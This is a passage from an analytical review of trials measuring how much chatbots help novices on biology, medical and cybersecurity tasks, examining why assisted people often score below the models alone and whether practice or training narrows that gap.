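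Assisted novices clearly outscored the best model on only one of these tests, Humanity's Last Exam, a public collection of very hard questions from many fields. They scored 0.278, against 0.211 for the best model and 0.107 for the average one. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model is particularly useful on less structured problems.

Eighteen questions are weak evidence for that conclusion. The novices' score of 0.278 is five right answers out of 18, and the best model's rate would have produced about four. The 95% interval around the novices' score runs from roughly 10% to 53%. A few participants also found the exam's questions online in full, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. If one of the five right answers came from such a page, the novices' lead over the best model would shrink to about one percentage point, and if two did,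 the model would be ahead.

### Different conditions for people and models

On the written tests, each model received the complete question in a standard format, with no worked examples. The novices received the same question as a document and decided what to type. They also had up to 90 minutes to try different approaches, search the internet and consult other models. Given these advantages, a reader might expect the novices to do at least as well as one model answering once.

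Novices also did not need to describe a task in the right terms on the written tests, because an expert had already written each question and anyone could paste it into a chatbot word for word. A lack of technical vocabulary therefore cannot explain much of the gap, although a lack of biological knowledge could still have kept novices from recognising the right answer.

Some participants evidently did something other than paste the question into an LLM. Zhang and colleagues published a few randomly chosen notes from participants. One person working on a molecular biology question asked an LLM to describe a procedure, then compared the answer choices with the description by hand. They also asked for facts to rule out particular choices and had the model check the result. This is a reasonable way to study, but each manual comparison can introduce an error, and on this test a single error loses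 the question. Another participant, working on Humanity's Last Exam, noticed that the models gave different answers depending on whether the prompt included the answer choices.

The test formats may also have differed. The study lists LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam as tests on which people chose a single answer, but says the models had to identify every correct statement on all the written tests. If so, the models took a harder version of both. The gap on LAB-Bench would then be larger than 0.211, and the novices' lead on Humanity's Last Exam would be at least partly due to the format.

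The 13-hour virology task offers no better comparison between people and models. The researchers accidentally left a required instruction out of the version they gave to people, so in one part of the task they had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for people but kept them for the models.

Novices doing lab work have to formulate their own questions. Hong and colleagues studied such work and found no clear benefit from LLMs on their main outcome. *From Protocol to Pipette* presents the two studies together as evidence that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. That may be right, but the studies differ in more than the manual skill they require. A novice whose cultured cells are dying has to notice what is wrong and describe it before a model can help, and the cloning plans that failed in the Active Site trial were intellectual work.

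### What participants wrote about checking

After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. Zhang and colleagues used language models to label these notes according to a codebook, which defined each behaviour and gave examples of what did and did not count. For instance, a note counted as verification only if the participant explicitly wrote that they had cross-checked something from an LLM. The researchers did not tell the labelling models which arm a note came from, although any mention of asking Claude reveals the arm.

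By this method, 83.1% of the LLM arm tried to verify the models' answers, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. In one published note, a participant described searching elsewhere to settle a disagreement between Claude and Gemini about whether water was suitable for a step. In the same arm, 80.5% asked for a direct answer.

Each percentage is the share of people who mentioned the behaviour at least once, so someone who checked one answer out of 30 counts the same as someone who checked all 30. The instructions probably also encouraged people to mention checking, because they included questions about when participants in the LLM arm had needed an internet search instead and when a model had been misleading. Someone who accepted every answer without checking would have had less to write about.

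The percentages also seem to be shares of tests taken rather than of people. They fit a total of 77 (83.1% is 64 out of 77), but the whole study had only 57 people. The ten people who took several written tests were most likely counted once for each test and, if so, their habits would dominate the figures.

Some of the other estimates from these notes look unreliable. In the study's statistical model, access to LLMs raised the share of responses that described correcting a major error by 37 percentage points, with an interval from 6 to 67. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that error correction may explain the benefit of LLMs better than the explanations that participants said they valued most. But in the simple counts, such a correction appears in only 17% of the LLM arm's records, compared with 10% in the internet arm. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the role of error correction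 remains uncertain.

Refusals probably did not cause the gap, since about 90% of the LLM arm's records contained no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

### Deference and good scores

Zhang and colleagues report that greater deference to the models was associated with better scores, but they give no figure for the strength of the association. They conclude that under-reliance can hurt performance, and expect it to hurt more as models outperform people on more tasks.

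Differences in question difficulty could also produce the association between deference and success, even if deferring helped no one. On easy questions, the models tend to agree and their answer looks plausible, so people accept it and are usually right. On hard questions, the models contradict each other, so people start checking, and many of them end up wrong whether or not they check.

Differences between participants could have the same effect. A person who pastes in the whole question or prefers the strongest model gets better and more consistent answers, and so has less reason to disagree with the model and scores higher. The higher score would then come from the prompt or the model rather than from deference. To measure the effect of deference, researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen group to submit the model's answer unchanged.

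The standalone scores are better evidence that deferring more to the models would have helped on some tests, because they don't depend on any correlation between participants. Anyone who had submitted the best model's answers on the molecular biology test would have scored almost twice as high as the average assisted novice. This assumes that the user knew which model to copy, and it applies only where the model is usually more reliable than the user's own judgement.

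The researchers also draw on earlier work showing that novices can rely too little on AI even when it outperforms them. They say only that poor reliance strategies "may partly explain" the gap, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

### Confident and often wrong

Novices with LLMs often rated their confidence between 90% and 100%. But when they said they were 100% confident, their average score was only about 45%. The internet arm scored about 35% at the same stated confidence. Both arms were badly overconfident, although the LLM arm's confidence matched its results somewhat more closely.

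The scoring explains some of this gap between confidence and accuracy. A person who judges 85% of the individual statements correctly will get all five right only 44% of the time, and may feel quite sure of an answer that is mostly correct but scores zero. This still does not justify a confidence rating of 100%.

Overconfidence is also an expected result of over-reliance, because a user who believes a fluent wrong answer will be both certain and mistaken. If most participants had instead been discarding right answers out of distrust, one might expect them to be less sure of what they submitted, although people can be very sure of their own ideas.

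The elicitation gap can arise even when users trust the models. A user who gives a weaker model half of the question and copies its wrong answer will score below the best model because of poor prompting and over-reliance. Four in five records show requests for direct answers, so this must have happened at least some of the time. Other users probably did reject right answers, perhaps after a second model had contradicted the first. Advice to trust chatbots more would help only with these rejected answers.

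Scale AI concludes in its summary of the study that risk depends on how people use models as well as on the models' capability. Much of the data needed to find out which habits hurt participants' results most already exists, because the study's platform logged nearly all the messages they sent. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often participants submitted something else after a model gave the right answer, or how often they accepted a model's wrong answer, but researchers could count both from the logs.

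The half-hourly answers may not show what people in the LLM arm believed before getting a model's advice, because they could consult a model before recording their first answer. *Novice Uplift?* proposes having the same people answer a question first without LLMs and then with them. This would be a poor way to measure uplift, since everyone would already have worked on the question before the second attempt, but it would show what each person initially believed and whether they were right to change their mind.

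## The same behaviour in medical and cybersecurity trials

On several tests in the Scale AI and SecureBio study, novices scored lower with chatbots than the chatbots did alone. Members of the public who asked chatbots about headaches and stomach pains also did worse than the chatbots alone, and researchers at a computer security contest blamed poor prompts for much of what went wrong. The vocabulary and methods of biology may therefore not explain the novices' lower scores.

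### Ten imaginary illnesses

The best medical evidence comes from a University of Oxford trial that Bean, Payne and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having a health problem, such as a severe headache that starts during a night at the cinema. Each person did up to two of the ten scenarios. Participants chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered.

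Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the list.

Participants in three arms used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as that of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Everyone in the LLM arms had to consult the model at least once, so the results can't be explained by people ignoring it, as some did in OpenAI's 2024 study. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and the same two questions.

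| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants with an LLM | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with LLMs (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not clearly differ in choosing what to do.

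The elicitation gap for identifying conditions is about 60 percentage points, but the scoring may exaggerate it. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, and wrong guesses were not penalised, so longer lists were more likely to score. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The question about the course of action did not reward long lists, because everyone had to choose one of five options. The gap on that question was about 13 points, and it was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

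Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg raised a different objection in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. She called the comparison with the models alone somewhat misleading, because people with experience of LLMs had probably written the queries. In fact the models received the scenarios themselves, but doctors had written these and put all the relevant facts in one place, which real patients don't do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and a prepared case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by asking questions. In a 1975 study that the paper cites, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases.

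### Where the right answers got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations and found that the models mentioned at least one relevant condition in 66% to 73% of them, or about 69% on average. About 26 of the 60 points were therefore lost because the model never made a correct suggestion. The other 34 or so were lost because people left the model's correct suggestion out of their answer.

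To see what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

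Nine in 30 is close to the 31% of all conversations in which no relevant condition came up. This suggests that incomplete descriptions account for much of the early loss, although with so few transcripts the match could be chance. Several users also asked mainly closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's replies could be.

The models also misinterpreted some messages. In two transcripts, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, it gave a correct answer first and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. People without medical training can sometimes correct a model's mistakes, as one user did after Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the pain of a kidney stone.

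The larger loss came when people chose among the model's suggestions. Conversations contained an average of 2.21 suggested conditions, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants gave in their final answers, 39% were on the list, so their choices were barely better than picking at random from the suggestions.

Someone who sees two plausible suggestions and picks the wrong one has under-relied on the model by rejecting a right answer and over-relied on it by accepting a wrong one, so "distrust" is a poor description of this behaviour. Participants could have raised their scores to about 69% by copying out every condition the model mentioned, but only because the scoring ignored wrong guesses. Two participants seem to have judged the answers by the model's manner, and one of them remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another apparently held back some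 symptoms to check the model's suggestions against them later.

Low effort may have played a part, since participants earned £2.25 each for dealing with illnesses they didn't have, which gave them little reason to keep asking questions. A person in real pain might try harder, or might be too frightened to describe the pain well. Before the trial, the researchers asked participants about their experience with LLMs, but in their discussion they draw no conclusion about whether experienced users did better.

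### Two accounts of one headache

Two participants using GPT-4o had the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is a dangerous bleed around the brain. Both mentioned a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, one wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model correctly told them to seek immediate medical attention. The other called it a "terrible headache". The model's reply, printed in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room and ordinary painkillers.

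Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that nobody knows why such a subtle change made so much difference. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three main problems in the trial, including that chatbots gave very different answers to slightly different questions.

But only one of the two people mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, as Bean and colleagues note beside the transcripts. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, and both people had been given this detail in the scenario. The bad advice therefore resulted at least partly from an incomplete description. Researchers could measure how much the omission mattered by sending both messages to GPT-4o many times, with and without the word "suddenly".

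It is hard to tell whether this example reflects a lasting limit or a passing habit. The user would have known an everyday word like "suddenly", but didn't know that it mattered. A practised chatbot user might still have included it, without recognising its importance, by routinely typing in every detail of the scenario. The model could also have asked how the headache began.

### Whether exams or simulated patients could replace people

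Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions to see whether testing the models alone would have predicted these failures. The models' exam scores were higher than the participants' scores in almost every comparison, but did little to predict where people would struggle. In several cases a model answered over 80% of the exam questions on a condition correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

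The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations between this simulated patient and the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Across scenarios, their success at naming conditions was unrelated to people's, and their success at choosing what to do was only weakly related. They also varied too little, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

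Even so, the simulated patients scored about 34 points below the models that read the whole scenario, and unfamiliarity with chatbots can't be the reason. The simulated patients had instructions to use simple language and keep their messages reasonably short, so some of the elicitation gap may come from conveying a case in a brief conversation, whether a person or a model does it. In choosing a course of action, the simulated patients did no worse than the models, scoring 57.3% against 56.3%.

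### Newer models and trained users

The Oxford trial ran from August to October 2024 and used models that are now old, none of them reasoning models. According to The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, participants also did not use the finished ChatGPT product, and the models ran without the standing instructions that can change how a chatbot deals with users. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too.

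The closest thing to a repeat with live users is *SymptomAI*, a Google study by Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026). Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described symptoms to a chatbot built on Gemini. The symptoms were their own, which removes one of the doubts about the Oxford trial. The researchers randomly assigned users to an ordinary chat, in which the user decided what to mention, or to one of four versions in which the model drew out more information before its final assessment.

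Among 517 people who had received a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, the four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the ordinary chat. An answer counted as accurate if the provider's diagnosis was among the model's five suggestions. It made no clear difference whether the model followed a fixed list of doctors' questions or chose its own.

This supports the idea that missing information limits models' performance, and that users can supply much of it when a model asks. But Breda and colleagues scored the model's list, not what the user concluded from it. In the Oxford trial, more than half of the gap arose after the model had made a correct suggestion, and better questions from the model would not necessarily help people choose from a list of five.

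Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested later models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on messages written in the style of a patient. They were responding to a report that ChatGPT Health, a consumer health chatbot, had underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. They objected that the earlier test forced the chatbot to choose a lettered answer and prevented it from asking questions. Their messages are closer to ordinary use, but no live user took part, and the Oxford simulation shows how misleading simulated users can be.

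Studies of people with medical training give mixed evidence on whether knowledge closes the gap. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with an LLM diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the LLM alone. Medical students gained far more in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 participants. Students with an LLM identified the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Nearly all of them had used LLMs before, so the trial can't separate the effect of medical knowledge from that of practice with chatbots.

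### RAND's cybersecurity trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, attempted three series of security challenges. Half of them had access to AI models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

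AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a series, and almost nobody completed the harder series with or without it. On the easiest series, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and five points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences in speed could also be due to chance.

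RAND's key findings include little about how people used the models, and nothing about prior experience with AI, trust or the quality of prompts. They are relevant to persistence, however. Novices gained most on the first questions of a series, and Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave beginners some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on, which would have made them less likely to abandon a line of inquiry.

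Half of the participants with AI also met at least one refusal, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. These people, roughly 16 of about 78, lost time because of the models' safeguards, not because they had failed to ask again.

RAND soon tried newer models on the same challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (June 2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models in Claude Code, an agent that can run commands and act on the results. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas the people in the trial had had up to eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and intervened mainly when a process got stuck.

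The retest shows that the trial's null result is a poor guide to present risk, but it is much less informative about why the participants failed. It used newer models and an agent that could carry out steps a chatbot user had to perform by hand, and RAND's own researchers replaced the volunteers. Any of these changes could explain the different result. Running the 2025 models in the same agent software would help show whether they lacked the ability or had it but participants failed to draw it out.

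### A security contest with the chat logs

A smaller study recorded much more of the users' behaviour. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 people, mostly undergraduates, through a 24-hour university contest. Contestants solved security puzzles by finding a hidden piece of text in each one. The researchers supplied an AI assistant, logged 2,299 messages, and surveyed participants before and after the contest.

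The researchers concluded that ineffective prompting and missing context often limited success more than the models' reasoning did. People who knew the subject wrote prompts with more technical detail and got better results. Novices wrote poor prompts, and some asked again and again in the hope of a better reply, which the researchers call "answer shopping". Counting follow-up questions would make these novices look like diligent users.

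Trust in the assistant fell over the day, particularly among those who knew most about security. They blamed flawed reasoning, invented details and code that didn't work. Confidence in chatbots also fell with use in the LLM arm of the Active Site trial. Yet many teams relied on the AI more as the contest went on, handing it larger and larger parts of the work.

Experience with AI seemed to make up for some lack of subject knowledge. People who knew little about security but had a lot of AI experience achieved competitive scores, while some with moderate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few puzzles. This gives the unfamiliarity explanation only limited support, because Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so people with high counts had practised solving security challenges as well as using chatbots.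 The groups were also small, with only nine people in the most experienced one.

The researchers also had autonomous agents attempt the same puzzles. They tried 12 combinations of agent software and Claude models, and the best would have come second in the contest. All the agent designs did badly with weaker models. Tang and colleagues take the top agents' success as evidence that the contestants were the bottleneck. That is plausible, but the agents could also run tools by themselves, and picking the best of 12 results makes any method look better. The comparison therefore has the same weakness as RAND's retest.

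### What carries over to biology

Participants in all three fields had difficulty giving the model the facts it needed and telling its good suggestions from its bad ones, so neither problem is specific to biology. Technical vocabulary can't be the whole cause, since the Oxford scenarios used ordinary language.

People can judge an answer more easily when they soon find out whether it is wrong. Contestants in a security contest can submit a solution and learn at once whether it is correct, so asking the chatbot repeatedly may eventually work. Oxford participants got no feedback. Laboratory feedback is often late and ambiguous, as it was at Los Alamos, so in this respect a biology novice is worse off than a security novice.

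LLMs can also either help or hurt participants' performance when the elicitation gap is wide. The Oxford participants did worse at naming conditions with an LLM than without one, while LLMs helped the novices in the Scale AI and SecureBio study. One likely reason is that the Oxford participants had better alternatives to an LLM, since the NHS website is free and easy to follow for common illnesses, while a search engine is much less help to a beginner with a difficult virology question.

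Other features of these trials don't carry over to biological uplift. None of the tasks needed manual skill, and how people spend a few minutes on a fictional headache case is weak evidence of how a committed attacker would behave.

Refusals vary with the model, the subject and the safeguards in place. They delayed many people in RAND's cybersecurity trial, but Scale Labs reports that they did not meaningfully limit novices' access to most of the relevant information in its biology study. A refusal rate from one field therefore shouldn't be used to correct an uplift estimate in another.

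## Whether practice and training make people better users

Patients who leave out symptoms and contestants who write vague prompts might do better with practice. Few studies have tested this while keeping the tool the same. The best evidence suggests that even brief training can help people get more out of a chatbot on written tasks. It is much less clear what people learn from months of use without training.

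### How beginners prompt

Researchers described the habits of inexperienced users soon after ChatGPT appeared. The best-known account is *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023). According to *An Empirical Categorization of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024), it found that people without AI expertise were largely inefficient at solving their tasks with chatbots, even though plain language makes chatbots look easy for anyone to use. *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks* (2026) describes another 2023 study, in which beginning programmers often worked by trial and error, trying another prompt when one failed instead of working out what had gone wrong.

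*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes 16 people who asked AI assistants for help with software. One of them said, "I think it works same as a search engine". Another typed keywords from the task and needed several rounds of clarification. Only two of the 16 broke the task into steps and got the output they wanted. Some participants thought guidelines on prompting were unnecessary because they found it faster to keep rewording their own prompts. Researchers call this the active user paradox, in which people are too busy using a tool to learn how it works, even when learning would save them time.

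Rewording questions is also a poor way to learn. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of research on prompting, notes that the same prompt can produce a different reply each time. Someone who rewords a question and gets a better answer can't easily tell whether the new wording helped or they were lucky.

### More practice, uneven skill

ChatGPT was still new when RAND ran its planning exercise in 2023. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which more than 70% of knowledge workers had access to generative AI by 2024, but only 20–30% reported regular productive use.

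Programmers have since come to use AI much more. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Code agent wrote about 4% of code changes on GitHub, a large code-sharing site. By June, the agent's users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). LLMs have also become popular with students. In a Texas experiment described in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), 69% of participants, mostly engineering students, liked to learn with LLMs, slightly more than chose YouTube (67%) or lectures (64%). None of these groups represents the general public, but volunteers from them would arrive at an uplift trial with far more practice than RAND's teams had.

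Growth in chatbot use also brings in beginners. Anthropic (2026) reported in its March Economic Index that personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of use on Claude's consumer site between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because new sign-ups included more casual users. The average user can therefore become less practised even while every individual gains experience, so a trial that recruits from the public may not get more skilled participants over time.

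Enthusiasm, long hours and technical experience are poor measures of skill. Anand and Idan found only a weak correlation (0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match) between preferring to study with LLMs and being good at using them, and some of the keenest students were among the less skilled. *Prompt Coach* (2026), a study of professional software developers, found almost no correlation (0.11) between years of programming experience and prompt quality. Coaching by an AI tutor raised the developers' scores, but the study graded their prompts with the same model and instructions that the tutor used for its feedback, so the developers may partly have learned to write what that grader scored highly.

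A better prompt doesn't always produce a better result either. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) grouped programming students by how they prompted and found no significant differences in how well they did the task, perhaps because the model could do the work even from a poor prompt. However, students who wrote good prompts aimed at understanding learned more than the others, which would matter if they later had to work without the model or judge its answers.

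### Trials of training

In the cleanest test of training, *Training for Technology* (Chen and Bao, 2026) randomly assigned 164 law students to take an exam with no LLM, with optional access to one, or with optional access after about ten minutes of training. The training raised the share of students who used the model from 26% to 41%. Trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than untrained students with the same access (p = 0.027), or about a third of a letter grade. Access without training did not improve performance.

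An uplift trial with only the untrained group would have produced a null result, partly because of the users' inexperience with chatbots. Training was assigned at random, and ten minutes was too short to teach anyone much law, so this is the strongest evidence that unfamiliarity can hide a model's usefulness.

It is less clear how the training worked. If it helped only by persuading another 15% of students to open the model, those students would have had to gain an average of 1.8 grade points, or about two letter grades, to raise the overall average by 0.27. A gain that large is hard to believe, so either the training also helped students who would have used the model anyway, or chance exaggerated the effect.

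Trials with doctors have found larger effects but provide weaker evidence about training. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The model barely helped. A later trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, used a similar design with GPT-4o and found a very large benefit. All 58 doctors in that trial had completed 20 hours of training, according to LUMS, the Pakistani university whose researchers worked on it. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), describes a course on using ChatGPT, writing prompts and evaluating the output.

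| Diagnostic reasoning score | Usual resources | With an LLM | LLM alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Trial in Pakistan (means) | 43% | 71% | about 83% |

After adjustment, the LLM raised scores by 27.5 percentage points in Pakistan (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2) and by 2 points in the earlier trial (−4 to 8). But the Pakistani researchers trained the doctors in both arms, so they could measure how much GPT-4o helped trained doctors but not how much the training contributed. The two trials also used different models and doctors from different health systems.

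Whether the trained doctors in Pakistan used the model better depends on the measure. They closed about 70% of the gap between the scores of doctors without the model and the score of the model alone, while doctors in the earlier trial closed about an eighth. Both groups still scored well below the model, by 11.5 points in Pakistan and about 16 in the earlier trial. A doctor who would score 43% without the model has more to gain from copying a good answer, and may find it easier to see that the model's answer is better.

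Goh and colleagues suggested that their doctors had written poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. All three problems are familiar from the biology trials. But the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that Goh's trial tested none of these explanations. To find out how much training contributes, researchers would have to randomise both the training and access to the model.

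Some attempts to improve how people use chatbots have done little or made things worse. Farach and colleagues ran an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., who all had access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Half got a standard lesson on its features. The other half learned to treat it as a "thought partner" and practiced refining its answers over several exchanges. On a writing task, the second group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the first averaged 17.3, but the difference was not significant.

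The test could easily have missed a benefit, because 68% of the documents got full marks. More people in the thought-partner group got a perfect score (77% against 62%), but the researchers chose that cut-off after seeing that the scores bunched at the top. The groups also worked at different times of day, and 55% of the thought-partner group handed in no document, compared with 37% of the others. In an earlier task, the thought-partner group had worked in pairs and followed a fixed procedure for using Copilot together. Those pairs scored about five points lower, out of 22, than pairs who used Copilot however they liked, and many couldn't complete the procedure.

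Anand and Idan had 179 participants spend three days teaching themselves how LLMs work, using either the free version of ChatGPT or any resource except an LLM. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final exam and the others 48%. How much students gained from ChatGPT depended on what Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence, the ability to write precise prompts, check the replies and refine the request. The gain had no clear link to grades or prior knowledge. Beginners in the subject gained more than advanced students did, but only if they had this competence.

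Skill with the tool mattered more than knowledge of the subject, which seems to support the passing-habit explanation. But the measure of competence is questionable, because the paper lists it among the things students assessed for themselves, then says the researchers inferred it from behaviour. The students were also using LLMs to learn about LLMs, so skill with the tool and knowledge of the subject overlapped more than they would in biology. And since competence was not randomly assigned, skilled users may have been better at teaching themselves.

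### Long-standing users of the same model

AI companies can compare new and experienced users on a larger scale than any trial can. In its March report, Anthropic examined conversations from one week in February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 when Anthropic also accounted for the model, the country and the type of use, so differences in the models people used can't explain it.

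The long-standing users also went back and forth with Claude more and were less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction, as one would expect if practice taught people to follow up.

But the users who remain after six months are not a random sample of those who joined. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 70% of their conversations and the other half in 50%, for an average of 60%. If a tenth of the first half and six-tenths of the second half quit within six months, those who remain will average about 64%, a 4-point gain without anyone having learned anything. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and notes that early adopters may have been more technical from the start.

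Other flaws in the comparison would make the effect of practice look smaller than it is. Someone who signed up a year ago may hardly have used Claude since, and a newcomer to Claude may have used ChatGPT for years. Claude itself rated whether each conversation had succeeded, without any information about what the user did with the answer. The true effect of practice could be smaller or larger than 4 points. Following the same people from their first week, and counting those who quit, would give a much better estimate.

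### METR's developers

In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). METR randomized by task rather than by developer, so each developer did some work with AI and some without.

METR began a second experiment that August with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Those ten now took an estimated 18% less time with AI than without it (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

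The change among the returning developers may reflect better tools as well as learning, since by late 2025 many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code. Comparing the returning developers with the new recruits partly avoids this problem, because both groups worked in the later period. The returning group's estimate was 14 points better, but with only ten people in the group, a difference of that size could easily be chance. There is also no sign that the new recruits had used AI less.

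METR considers even these estimates unreliable because keen AI users stayed away. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people.

When disappointed users leave, as they may have done in Anthropic's data, experience looks more valuable than it is. METR's experiment probably understates AI's benefit, because the people who expected most from AI were missing. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimated what the missing developers and tasks might have added, and arrived at a speed-up of about 20% using assumptions that deliberately favoured a large effect.

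Biology trials could run into the same difficulty, because they need a control group that can use the internet but not chatbots. Volunteers who rely on chatbots may refuse to join a study that could assign them to that group, or may quit if it does. In Anand and Idan's experiment, 20 people dropped out of the group without LLMs, compared with nine from the group with them.

### What practice with a chatbot doesn't teach

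Some good habits need almost no knowledge of the subject. Anyone can learn to paste in the whole question, attach a photograph, or tell the model that its advice didn't work. Spotting a wrong answer and knowing what to ask next are harder.

Anthropic studied about 400,000 agentic coding sessions held in Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026, and tried to separate users' knowledge of the problem from their programming skill. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a program had to enforce could count as an expert without knowing how to code.

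Users rated as novices reached a verified success, backed by evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Novices also gave up more readily. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those by novices ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% of the others. Working in software mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

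This suggests that people may drop a promising line of inquiry partly because they lack knowledge. A user who understands the task can tell a fixable error from a dead end. However, the ratings didn't measure knowledge alone. Claude based them on how precisely people gave instructions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected it or it corrected them. Giving precise instructions is a prompting skill, and a session in which Claude keeps correcting the user is probably already going badly. Some of the link between "expertise" and success therefore comes from how expertise was rated.

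Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users, with little more for experts. If the same is true in biology, a user may need only a working grasp of the subject, which chatbots can help people acquire. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic with or without AI, then took a test without it. The AI group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st, and still had the advantage a week later.

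Guidance on what to ask next can also help. Anand and Idan gave some novices a list of the essential topics and a sensible order to study them in. These novices did modestly but significantly better than those who used ChatGPT without a guide. Students who knew very little at the start seemed to get no particular advantage from ordinary access to ChatGPT. Anand and Idan suggest that these students didn't know enough to ask good questions or recognise a misleading explanation.

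Individuals can therefore gain the subject knowledge they lack, but this takes longer than breaking a habit of typing short prompts, and every new group of novices starts without that knowledge.

### When trust is too high

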